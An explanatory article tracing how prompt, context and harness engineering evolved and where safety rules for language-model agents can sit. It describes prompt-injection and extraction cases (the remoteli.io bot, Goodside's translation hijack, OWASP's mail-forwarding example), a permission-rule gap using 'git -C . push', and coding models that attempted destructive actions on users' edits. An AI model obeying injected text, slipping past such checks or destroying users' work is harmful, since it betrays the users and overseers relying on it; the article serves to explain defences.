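# From Prompts to Harnesses: How the Vocabulary for Steering Language Models Changed

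## The parts of a language-model system and the places a rule can be put

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can answer a question or draft a letter, but to fix software or sort someone's mail, it needs other software around it. Since 2020, the people who build with these models have called their work prompt engineering, then context engineering (2025), harness engineering (early 2026) and loop engineering (June 2026). Each name draws attention to a different part of the system. The parts have different authors, and a safety rule in one part can fail in ways that the same rule in another cannot. The changes of name are therefore relevant to who keeps these systems safe.

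### The model and the text it receives

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. The model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Post-training then shapes how it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses requests. The weights stay fixed while people use the model.

A call is one run of the model, from input to output. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI company Hugging Face, explains that the model answers one prompt and stops, keeping no memory from one call to the next. A chatbot can seem to remember the last question because other software sends the earlier conversation to the model again along with the new message.

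The prompt is the text that goes into a call. In a finished product, the user writes only a small part of it. The developer puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. The prompt and the model's output must together fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account in one call. Developers measure the window in tokens, the small pieces that software splits text into for the model.

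The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Hugging Face uses "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, for the probability of each possible action in a given situation. The model's weights and the text in the prompt both shape those probabilities. An instruction to a model makes some actions more likely and others less likely, so it is weaker than an instruction in ordinary code.

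### One request through an agent

An agent is a model that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A model can produce only text, so to run a program or open a file it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary code must then read the request and act on it.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) follows one request through Codex, the company's coding agent. The user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

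1. Code builds the prompt. To the user's one sentence Codex adds its own instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, any guidance the user keeps on file, and the name of the current folder.
2. Code sends all this to the model. The model returns a tool call to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file.
3. Code runs the command on the user's computer and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
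4. Code sends the longer prompt back. The file's contents are now in the context window, and the model can return a further call, such as an edit to the file.
5. The cycle goes on until the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it. Code treats that message as the signal to stop, shows it to the user and waits.

This cycle is the agent loop. The model only produces the text that each call returns, and code does everything else. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. When a session passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter substitute so that work can continue.

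In its simplest form, the loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, even if it hasn't. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. An agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The builder has to write a separate check to find that out.

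### What "harness" covers

The code in that walk-through is Codex's harness. In the broad sense, a harness is everything in an agent except the model. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an equation: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness.

Harnesses vary widely in size. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven, nearly all for coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines of code, with one tool and limits on cost and number of steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools. The paper sorts the contents of all eleven under seven headings: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and ways for others to add features.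 A small harness may have nothing under a heading, as with Mini-SWE-Agent, which coordinates no other agents.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from the Old French *harneis*, a soldier's gear, to the straps that tie a horse to a cart. Programmers later used it in "test harness", meaning code that runs other code under controlled conditions. The term "evaluation harness" came next, for software that gives an agent a series of test tasks, records what it does and grades the results. SWE-bench, a widely used test built from real software problems, has a harness of this kind. An evaluation harness wraps a complete agent to measure it, including the agent harness that wraps the model and lets it act. The resulting score therefore measures the model and its agent harness together.

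"Scaffold" is an older near-synonym for "harness", common in research, and Anthropic uses the two words interchangeably. Some authors separate them. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions, and "harness" more narrowly for the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. A framework, by contrast, is a library, such as LangChain, from which a programmer builds an agent. Authors also disagree about how much a harness must contain, though most would recognise the loop above as its core.

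### One rule in five places

An assistant that reads and files a person's email might be given the rule that it must not delete anything without asking. OWASP, a software-security organisation, describes a closely related case in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. An assistant needs only to summarise incoming mail, but the plug-in its developer chose can also send messages. An attacker writes an email whose text steers the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP recommends changes outside the model: a plug-in that can only read mail, an account permission that covers only reading, and a person who presses "send" on every draft.

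The deletion rule can sit in at least five places.

| Where the rule sits | Who writes it | Who can change it | Can the model fail to follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model's developer | Whoever can retrain the weights, usually only the developer | Yes |
| A sentence in the prompt | The assistant's builder, or the user in a message | The same people, by editing text | Yes |
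| A line in a context file | The user, a team or an IT department | Anyone with the right to edit the file | Yes |
| A check in code before the delete tool runs | The harness builder, or a user or administrator through settings | Whoever controls the code or the settings | No, for every call the check recognises |
| An account with no right to delete | The mail provider defines the right; the user or an administrator grants it | The account's owner or administrator | No, the mail server refuses |

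**Trained behaviour.** A developer would train the rule in by letting the model practise on mailboxes and rewarding it for asking before it deletes. OpenAI did something similar for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, because earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. During training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The vendor OwnYourAI lists a score of 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for the model before it. Training still doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the rule. Developers may also publish the conduct they are aiming for, as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) does for Anthropic. A company that only rents the model can't train a rule into it.

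A builder can put a rule in the prompt as a sentence, such as "Never delete a message without asking the user first." This takes a minute to write and takes effect on the next call. If the rule works badly, the builder can edit it, whereas fixing a mistake in training requires training the model again. But the sentence shares the context window with everything else, including emails that can contain their own instructions. The harness can also drop a rule that the user typed in conversation when it compacts the session.

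A rule can be **a line in a context file**, a file of standing guidance that the harness automatically loads into the prompt. The best-known examples belong to coding agents, but an email assistant could use one too. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes Claude Code's version, CLAUDE.md. Claude Code loads the file at the start of every session and rereads the project's main copy from disk after compaction, so a rule in that copy lasts. An IT department can install a company-wide version that individual users cannot switch off, and teams and individuals can add their own. Claude Code combines all of these files without letting one override another. Anthropic warns that if two of them conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. It doesn't guarantee strict compliance even with a clear instruction, because the model receives the file's contents as one more message.

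Training, prompts and context files all affect how likely a model is to follow a rule, and small failure rates compound over repeated use. In Anthropic's example from testing, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). If the email assistant follows the deletion rule on 99 occasions out of 100, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it follows the rule 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

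**A check in code** runs in the harness, which inspects each tool call before executing it. The model can still write a call to delete a message, but if the call matches a rule that requires permission, the harness asks the user and does not run the call if the user says no. In Claude Code, a user or administrator writes such rules as settings, and the program looks for a matching "deny" rule first, then "ask", then "allow". Anthropic describes these rules as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A builder who needs finer judgement can write a hook, which is code that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point. According to Anthropic, a hook can reject a call, but its approval does not override a "deny" or "ask" rule.

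The weak point is now the check's coverage. A Claude Code rule that blocks commands beginning `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Likewise, a check on the email assistant's delete tool does not cover a separate tool that empties the trash, or a general command line from which the agent can reach the mail server. Claude Code can reach files through its built-in tools or through shell commands, and the University of Vermont warns its staff that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Approval prompts also depend on the user, who may well approve one without reading it after approving forty that morning.

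**An account with no right to delete.** Here the limit lies outside the agent. An app that works with Gmail holds a credential whose scope the user is asked to approve. Google's `gmail.readonly` scope lets an app view messages and settings. With `gmail.modify`, the app can also write and send mail, but it cannot permanently delete a message without going through the trash. The mail server enforces the limit, so neither an odd model output nor a bug in the harness can bypass it, provided the agent cannot reach another credential. OWASP recommends that the system holding the data, rather than a language model, decide what is allowed.

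However, the account limit changes the rule. The user wanted an assistant that asks before deleting, but with a read-only account it cannot delete even after the user says yes. A lecture at UT Austin distinguishes two questions for anyone setting up an agent: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Account rights determine only what the agent can touch. To keep the rule as the user meant it, a builder also needs a check in code, and perhaps an account that can move mail to the trash but not permanently delete it.

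de Macedo draws a line through the five places with a single test: a control counts only if it works whether or not the model cooperates. The code check and the account limit pass. Training, the prompt and the context file fail, which does not make them useless. A model that rarely tries to delete things sets off fewer permission prompts, and it gives some protection where the check has a gap. OpenAI itself used two places at once for GPT-5.3-Codex, adding instructions to the Codex prompt on top of the training. The subject has meanwhile climbed the security agenda. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for the weakness that lets a model's faulty or manipulated output cause damage, stood sixth in its 2025 list of risks and third in the list that OWASP (2026) published in September.

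### What "moving out of the model" means

When a builder puts a check in front of the delete tool, code enforces a rule that the builder used to rely on the model to follow, or on the user to watch for lapses. People who describe this history often speak of rules or functions "moving out of the model", but nothing literally leaves the weights. Any tendency to ask before deleting that the model learned in training is still there.

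Compaction in Codex shows the same shift on the user's side. Bolin recounts that in an early version the user had to notice that a session was getting long and type a command to shorten it. Codex now does this automatically when the session passes a set limit. Barbaste and colleagues found a similar change in safety rules. They compared the source code of eight harnesses with the versions they had studied three months earlier, and found that builders were moving policy on how an agent should behave out of prompts and into configuration.

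The code that takes over a job may call a model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has an "auto" mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The harness controls when that review happens and what follows from it, but the judgement about each action comes from the classifier, another machine-learning model that can also be wrong.

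## 2020 to 2022: prompts take over work once done by training

Before 2020, builders also used training to fit a language model to a particular task, usually through fine-tuning. For example, a company that wanted to sort customer reviews collected reviews that people had already marked as positive or negative, then trained a general model further on them until its weights suited that task. This typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of marked examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Each new task required a new set of examples and another round of training.

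Their paper introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested whether text in the prompt could replace the extra training.

### A task in a page of text

Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-3 in three ways, none of which changed the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction in plain language. A one-shot prompt added one solved example, and a few-shot prompt added as many as would fit in the 2,048-token context window, usually 10 to 100.

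One of their tests, LAMBADA, gives a short passage and asks for its last word. A model trained only to continue text has no way of knowing that the passage should end there, and it may well offer a word that carries the sentence on. The researchers therefore laid the task out as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, with solved examples like this one:

`Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob`

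An unsolved line in the same format followed the solved ones:

`George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a ____. →`

GPT-3 then continued the text. After several lines in which a single fitting word follows the arrow, the most likely continuation is another single fitting word, here presumably "bat", even though the prompt contained no such instruction. In this format GPT-3 got 86.4% of the answers right, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier system. It did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because it needs several to pick up the pattern. The effect of the format also depended on the size of the model, and the smallest version's accuracy fell by almost 20%.

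| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| SuperGLUE (average of eight language tasks) | – | – | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Word in Context (one of those eight) | – | – | 49.4 | 76.1 |

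Prompting still trailed training on some tasks, as the lower rows show, but it needed far fewer examples. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 was given 32 examples per task, 256 in all, and scored slightly higher than BERT-Large, an older model that scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. Someone with no dataset and no training in machine learning could now specify a task in an afternoon. Outside OpenAI, prompting was at first the only way to do this with GPT-3, because in June 2020 the company's API (the service through which other people's programs call the model) did not offer fine-tuning, according to Gwern's *GPT 3*.

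Brown and colleagues left open what the examples in a prompt do. GPT-3 could remove stray punctuation from a scrambled word 8% of the time with no examples and 67% of the time with them. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, so the model seems to have learned the task from the examples. But the examples can't have taught it French, so for translation they can only have pointed to something it had already learned in training.

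### "Prompt programming" and "prompt engineering"

If a prompt mostly points to abilities the model already has, a failed attempt may only mean that the prompt was bad. Gwern, an independent writer who was among the first outsiders to test GPT-3 at length, wrote on Twitter in July 2020 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (Gwern, 2020), adding that nearly every time GPT-3 seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings eventually worked. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings on the Word in Context test and got no better than chance, but Gwern reports that better prompts later raised the score above 70%. This is also a problem for anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities, since a low score may reflect the tester's prompt rather than the model's abilities.

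Gwern called the new skill "prompt programming" to suggest that a prompt, like a program, needs developing and testing, can have bugs, and can be hacked. Gwern has kept revising the essay that explains this, so readers can't tell from it which month the phrase first appeared.

The earliest securely dated use of "prompt engineering" is in *Knock knock; Who's there?* (Benson, 2020), a September 2020 blog post that explained to non-programmers how people were building the first GPT-3 apps. Earlier uses may exist. Benson's example is an app that recommends sights, with a prompt that lists three cities, each followed by three landmarks, and then the city the user typed. For Madrid, GPT-3 returned the Gran Via, the Santiago Bernabéu stadium, Torre Tagle, "La Gran Espanola" and Toledo. The list followed the format, but Torre Tagle is a palace in Lima and Toledo is a different city. Benson wrote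 that developers had found most such prompts by trial and error, and that the "real power" would come from a second wave of apps that fine-tuned the model.

Both names appear in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), an early attempt to formalize the craft. Until then, they noted, people had mostly shared what worked on blogs and social media. They tested French-to-English translation on two of the smaller GPT-3 models, scoring the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. On the larger of the two, a prompt in the style of the GPT-3 paper with ten solved examples scored 27.9. A prompt with no examples, just "French:" followed by the sentence and then "English:", scored 33.3. Adding one example to that simple prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a story to be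 continued.

The experiment covers only one task, and on the smaller model the ten examples still scored slightly higher than the bare colons. The GPT-3 paper had also reported a score of 38.3 for a comparable model with 64 examples, which Reynolds and McDonell could not try to reproduce. Still, the experiment shows that wording and layout could matter as much as examples, and that the published zero-shot scores had understated what the model could do.

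Reynolds and McDonell advised prompt writers to remember that the model predicts how anyone might continue a text, not just how one sensible person would. A good prompt therefore has to rule out the continuations that the writer doesn't want. For example, if someone wants a patient tutor, an instruction to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes might produce a comic dialogue in which the tutor objects to everything and grows steadily more exasperated. They thought it more reliable to set the text up as a conversation between a teacher and a student, which implies all the desired qualities without listing them. A builder who wanted to write a safety rule into a prompt in 2021 faced the same difficulty, because GPT-3 treated the rule as more text to continue.

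### Asking for the steps

GPT-3 was poor at problems that take several steps. Within months of its release, users found that it did better when led through them one step at a time, a discovery made partly through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on the model. Reynolds and McDonell credit Zachary Robertson and the Twitter user KaryoKleptid with dialogues that led GPT-3 through a mathematical problem this way. According to Gwern, the model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, so writing down an intermediate result lets the next step start from there.

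In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues at Google tested this in a controlled experiment. They gave models a few-shot prompt, with eight solved problems for most of the arithmetic tests, and varied only what the examples contained. In the best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first includes the steps: two cans of three make six balls, and five plus six is 11. A revised edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) classes the technique as few-shot learning, because the examples now demonstrate a way of working as well as a type of answer.

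Adding reasoning steps to the examples in the prompt raised the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, from about 18% to 57% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The best earlier system, a GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task with a second model to check its answers, had reached 55%. To find out why the steps helped, Wei and colleagues tried replacing them with a row of dots, to see whether a longer output was enough, and tried putting them after the answer. Neither version did much better than the ordinary prompt, so it seems to matter that the model writes actual reasoning before it answers. Small models did not improve, and the steps they wrote were fluent but did not make sense.

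Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), dropped the examples and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Their method called the model twice. The first call produced the reasoning, and a few lines of code then sent it back with the words "Therefore, the answer is" so that the second call would return an answer the researchers could score. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic test MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. A different wording, "Let's think about this logically," worked nearly as well on MultiArith, at 74.5%, but "Don't think. Just feel." reached only 18.8%. Worked examples with the steps written out still did better on MultiArith, at 93.0%.

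*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) pooled results from more than 100 papers and found that chain-of-thought prompting gave large gains mainly in mathematics and logic, and small gains elsewhere.

### Training takes some of the work back

A model trained only to continue text may continue an instruction instead of following it. OpenAI illustrated this with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old, as if it were completing a list of exercises. Skilled prompt writers could work around this, but most people didn't know how.

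Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with the problem in post-training when they built InstructGPT, which they described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to make the main model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

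People who compared the results preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. More to the point here, they preferred it 71% of the time even when GPT-3 had the help of a few-shot prompt. A version with 1.3 billion weights beat the original with 175 billion. Plain requests now did much of what carefully arranged examples had done before. (The model on which "Let's think step by step" worked so well, text-davinci-002, had itself been through instruction training of this kind.)

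A little later, developers also began training models to reason step by step without a chain-of-thought prompt. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from models that answer at once to "thinking" models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released o1, its first such model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a model problems with checkable answers, rewarded correct results in the required format, and supplied no examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% as it learned to write long chains of steps. OpenAI told developers that they did not need to ask its reasoning models to think step by step.

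In 2019, product builders fine-tuned a model for one task on data they had chosen. With InstructGPT and its successors, the model's developer instead trains general habits once, for every customer. Builders get a model that follows instructions and reasons without special prompting, but they have no say in whose preferences the contractors expressed or what the reward model learned from them.

### The prompt engineer

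The job title "prompt engineer" was briefly prominent in 2023, just after ChatGPT had introduced the general public to prompting and when training had already begun to make some prompting skills unnecessary. Early that year Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at up to $335,000 a year, and newspapers described prompt engineering as the job of the future that needed no coding. Most people who tried to make a living from prompts earned less. Wiktionary's *prompt engineering* entry quotes a press article from the same period in which one practitioner calls it "still a side hustle" that had brought in just over 800 euros since September.

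Job advertisements give a better idea of how common the role was. Vu and Oppenlaender collected 20,662 LinkedIn postings for *Prompt Engineer: Analyzing Skill Requirements in the AI Job Market* (2025). Only 72, about one in 290, were for prompt engineers, so the role was clearly rare. Those 72 postings listed communication skills about as often as knowledge of AI, and rather more often than prompt design, but these proportions are rough because the sample is small.

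By then the *Wall Street Journal* was calling the role obsolete. Its 2025 report cited figures from the job site Indeed showing that American searches for the title rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at 20 to 30. The newspaper gave two reasons: models had become better at working out what a user wants, and companies were teaching ordinary employees to write prompts instead of hiring a specialist. These reasons suggest that the skill had spread or become less necessary, not that prompts had stopped mattering. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that software teams were by this time keeping prompts in their code repositories and revising them like code.

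The term was also losing standing, even as it entered the dictionaries. Oxford Languages' *Spring 2024 update* (2024) added "prompt engineering" alongside "generative AI" and "training data". A year later, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gave up on it. He had defended the term, hoping it would convey how hard it is to construct a prompt that works reliably. But he conceded that most people took it to be "a laughably pretentious term for typing things into a chatbot", and he thought the meaning people infer from a term is the one that sticks. He preferred "context engineering", a newer term that was then gaining ground.

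In a passage that Willison quoted in April 2023, the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto complained that many self-described prompt engineers were only "blind prompting", which meant trial and error with little or no testing. He wanted to reserve the name for people who measured how well a prompt worked. In *Prompt engineering*, the librarian Aaron Tay admits he disliked the term at first because people shared very long prompts and promised magical results. Hashimoto's distinction was sound, but the public had no reason to observe it, because anyone could type into a chatbot and careful prompting looked much the same from the outside.

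### Where developers looked for safe behaviour

Hardly anyone in 2020 thought of the prompt as a place for safety rules. Brown and colleagues traced GPT-3's harmful output mainly to its training data, writing that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". They tested openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and found that for 83% of them, the model was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. Adding "competent" before each occupation nearly doubled the average skew towards men on their logarithmic scale. But they used prompts to measure the bias and did not propose better prompts as the cure. They suggested that future work could include learning the model's objective from people, which is roughly what InstructGPT later did.

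OpenAI's researchers expected the model's unreliability to limit deliberate misuse for now. Even a disinformation bot that made sense 99% of the time, they argued, would need a person to remove the other 1%. OpenAI also controlled access by making outside developers apply to use the API and setting conditions on what they built. According to Gwern, it required AI Dungeon to run toxicity filters, so code outside the model was already being used for safety years before anyone spoke of harness engineering. The game's operator had meanwhile fine-tuned its own version of GPT-3 on adventure stories. A user who examined those stories in 2021 found that they included rape, torture and the abuse of children. Gwern blamed this material for how often the game's stories ended in gruesome deaths, the kind of output the filters were meant to catch.

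InstructGPT moved the main responsibility to post-training, and so to OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues reported that it invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it had to stick to a given text (21% of the time against 41%). Its toxicity depended on the prompt. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when InstructGPT was asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

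That last result follows from how OpenAI trained the model. While collecting the training data, OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following bad ones. This improved ability to follow instructions made written rules worth trying, because a sentence such as "be respectful" now had a measurable effect. It also let anyone else who could get text into the prompt give the model orders, which is the weakness behind the attack that became known in 2022 as prompt injection.

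## 2022 to 2024: system prompts, prompt injection and the limits of written rules

On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released remoteli.io, a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet about remote work. Its prompt included a line of English instructions, which users soon got the bot to repeat. The line apparently told it to respond "with a positive attitude towards remote work in the 'we' form". GPT-3 could have made the wording up, but it fits the bot's other replies. Users also got the bot to make threats. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named his favourite reply, "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the episode.

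The threat followed the rule, since it used the "we" form and was very positive about remote work, but the startup had apparently not thought to forbid threats. Google had a similar problem with a LaMDA demo that was supposed to talk only about dogs. A user whom Willison quoted the same week said it would discuss something else if asked to "say something dog related at the end so it counts".

### The application developer as author

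By 2024 the system prompt was the usual place for such rules. In the OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) list safety guidelines among the system prompt's contents and note that only the application developer can supply it. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes typical wording, which requires the model to help users in a caring, respectful and honest way and to avoid harmful, unethical or biased content.

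Other rules apply to only one product. The OpenAI paper gives the example of a system prompt for "BudgetBuddy", an invented chatbot that tracks spending and must never offer professional financial advice. OpenAI could not sensibly train that rule into a model that all its customers use, because another customer might be building a tool for financial advisers. The model's developer still decided what the model would refuse in general, but whoever built a product now set the rules for it.

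Writing a system prompt took no knowledge of machine learning or security. Wallace and colleagues note that a system prompt may contain passwords, and that many developers tell the model to keep the whole text secret. Users could often get the model to reveal it by asking.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Willison first published his post three days before the bot appeared, and later updated it to mention the bot. The post described an experiment by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French. The text was an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must not follow them, but GPT-3 output the taunt again.

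Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless website looks up a user by inserting whatever the visitor typed directly into a database command. A visitor who types code instead of a name can make the database run it, and perhaps delete every user record. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database a command with a placeholder and sending the value separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command.

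GPT-3's interface required developers to join their own text and the user's into one string. Willison wanted separate fields for instructions and data, but one OpenAI model already had them, and attacks placed in the data field still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that a real separation looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the design of language models at the time.

The interface keeps the system prompt and the user's message in separate fields, but software combines them, along with any web page or email, into a single sequence of tokens for the model. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but they are part of the same sequence, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. A developer's rule, such as "never give legal advice", and a stranger's instruction to disregard it both work by changing the probabilities of the next tokens. A written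 rule is therefore not what engineers call a security boundary, meaning a control that holds no matter what an attacker types. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

Wallace and colleagues distinguish attacks by who supplies the text. In a direct injection, the user of a product tries to override its developer's instructions, as people did with the remote-work bot. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a search result. A jailbreak differs slightly in that it targets the refusals that the model's developer trained in, and it need not conflict with the system prompt.

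Direct injection against a bot that can only tweet mostly embarrasses its owner. Indirect injection is worse because it may harm a user who did nothing unusual, and the damage grows with what the model can do. In OWASP's example, an indirect injection makes a mail assistant forward sensitive messages to an attacker.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with the operating system's full privileges. They proposed training models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, and the user's messages priority over the output of tools.

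A model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be safe from injection but useless. If the system prompt sets up a car-sales bot and the user writes "use spanish", the bot should switch to Spanish, but it should not agree to sell a car for a dollar. The team therefore called a lower-ranking instruction "aligned" if it fit the goals and rules above it, and "misaligned" if it conflicted with them or was unrelated to them. They produced training examples of both kinds.

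For aligned instructions, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and break them into pieces. They spread the pieces across the system prompt and the user's message, then trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text, or to refuse if no such answer was possible.

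The examples for tasks like translation and summarising show how training can teach a model to follow a rule that is no longer in its prompt. In these tasks, the model should treat any instructions in the user's text as material to work on. To collect good answers, the researchers added a temporary system prompt telling the model to do this. It sometimes failed, so they used GPT-4 to find the bad answers and discarded them. They trained the model on the remaining answers with the temporary prompt removed. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant distracting instructions in search results, and trained the main model to give the answer it would have given without those instructions.

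OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had the same general training but none of the hierarchy data. Robustness improved on all the main tests, with the largest gain, 63%, against attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than a browser, which suggests the model had learned more than how to resist the specific attacks it was trained on.

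The team also tried the easier alternative of describing the ranking in the system prompt. Training worked far better, although combining it with the written description sometimes helped a little more. The trained model refused more often on two sets of harmless requests that the researchers had designed to look like attacks. On ordinary requests, it did about as well as before.

In this first version, the researchers assumed that any instruction in a web page or a tool's output was misaligned, which is too strict for an agent whose user has asked it to follow the steps in a document. They also expected powerful attacks to keep working, and left open whether models could become robust enough for high-stakes use. Later researchers have refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example,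 extends it to five levels and weights the training by how serious a violation is.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave and contains a ranking of the same kind. It puts OpenAI's own rules above the application developer's, and the developer's above the user's. OpenAI therefore trained its models to follow the developer's system prompt even when users tried to talk them out of it, but not when it conflicted with OpenAI's rules. The company still trains this way. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it teaches the model the Spec through many varied examples of the Spec's principles in real situations.

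When a model is trained to rank instructions by source, the surrounding code has to label each source correctly. The model relies on the labels alone, so if a harness puts text from a web page under the system prompt's label, the model will tend to give that text the system prompt's authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge such labels, and therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement.

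### Filters and rails around the model

The other approach was to leave the model unchanged and inspect its inputs and outputs. The simplest tool for this is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) compares several. OpenAI's moderation service checks whether a response fits the company's usage policy. Llama Guard, a small version of the Llama 2 language model further trained on a collection of attacks, reads text and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe". The application's code then acts on the result, for example by replacing the response with an apology.

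*NeMo Guardrails* (2023) introduced a more elaborate system from the chip company NVIDIA. It sits between the application and the model, and all traffic passes through it. The developer writes "rails" in a small language called Colang, giving examples of what users might say and the course the conversation should then take. A developer could use it to keep BudgetBuddy away from investment tips. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) and the safety-landscape survey explain how it handles a message:

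1. The software converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the developer's examples with the most similar vectors. A question about which shares to buy should land near the examples of requests for investment advice.
2. If it finds a good match, it follows the course that the developer laid down. Otherwise it shows a language model the most similar courses and has it choose the next step.
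3. It carries out that step. This may mean asking the language model to write a safe answer.

Such rails can keep a conversation on topic, block false or offensive content, or stop a model from running malicious code or calling outside programs in risky ways. A developer can change them without retraining the model, which matters because, as NVIDIA's researchers pointed out, nobody can build a custom model for every task and topic.

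However, the "programmable" part depends on the software first guessing which example a message matches. If the guess is wrong, the software follows the wrong course. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* makes the same point about classifiers. A classifier's verdict is not guaranteed to be correct, because it depends on how well the model understands the categories and how accurate it is.

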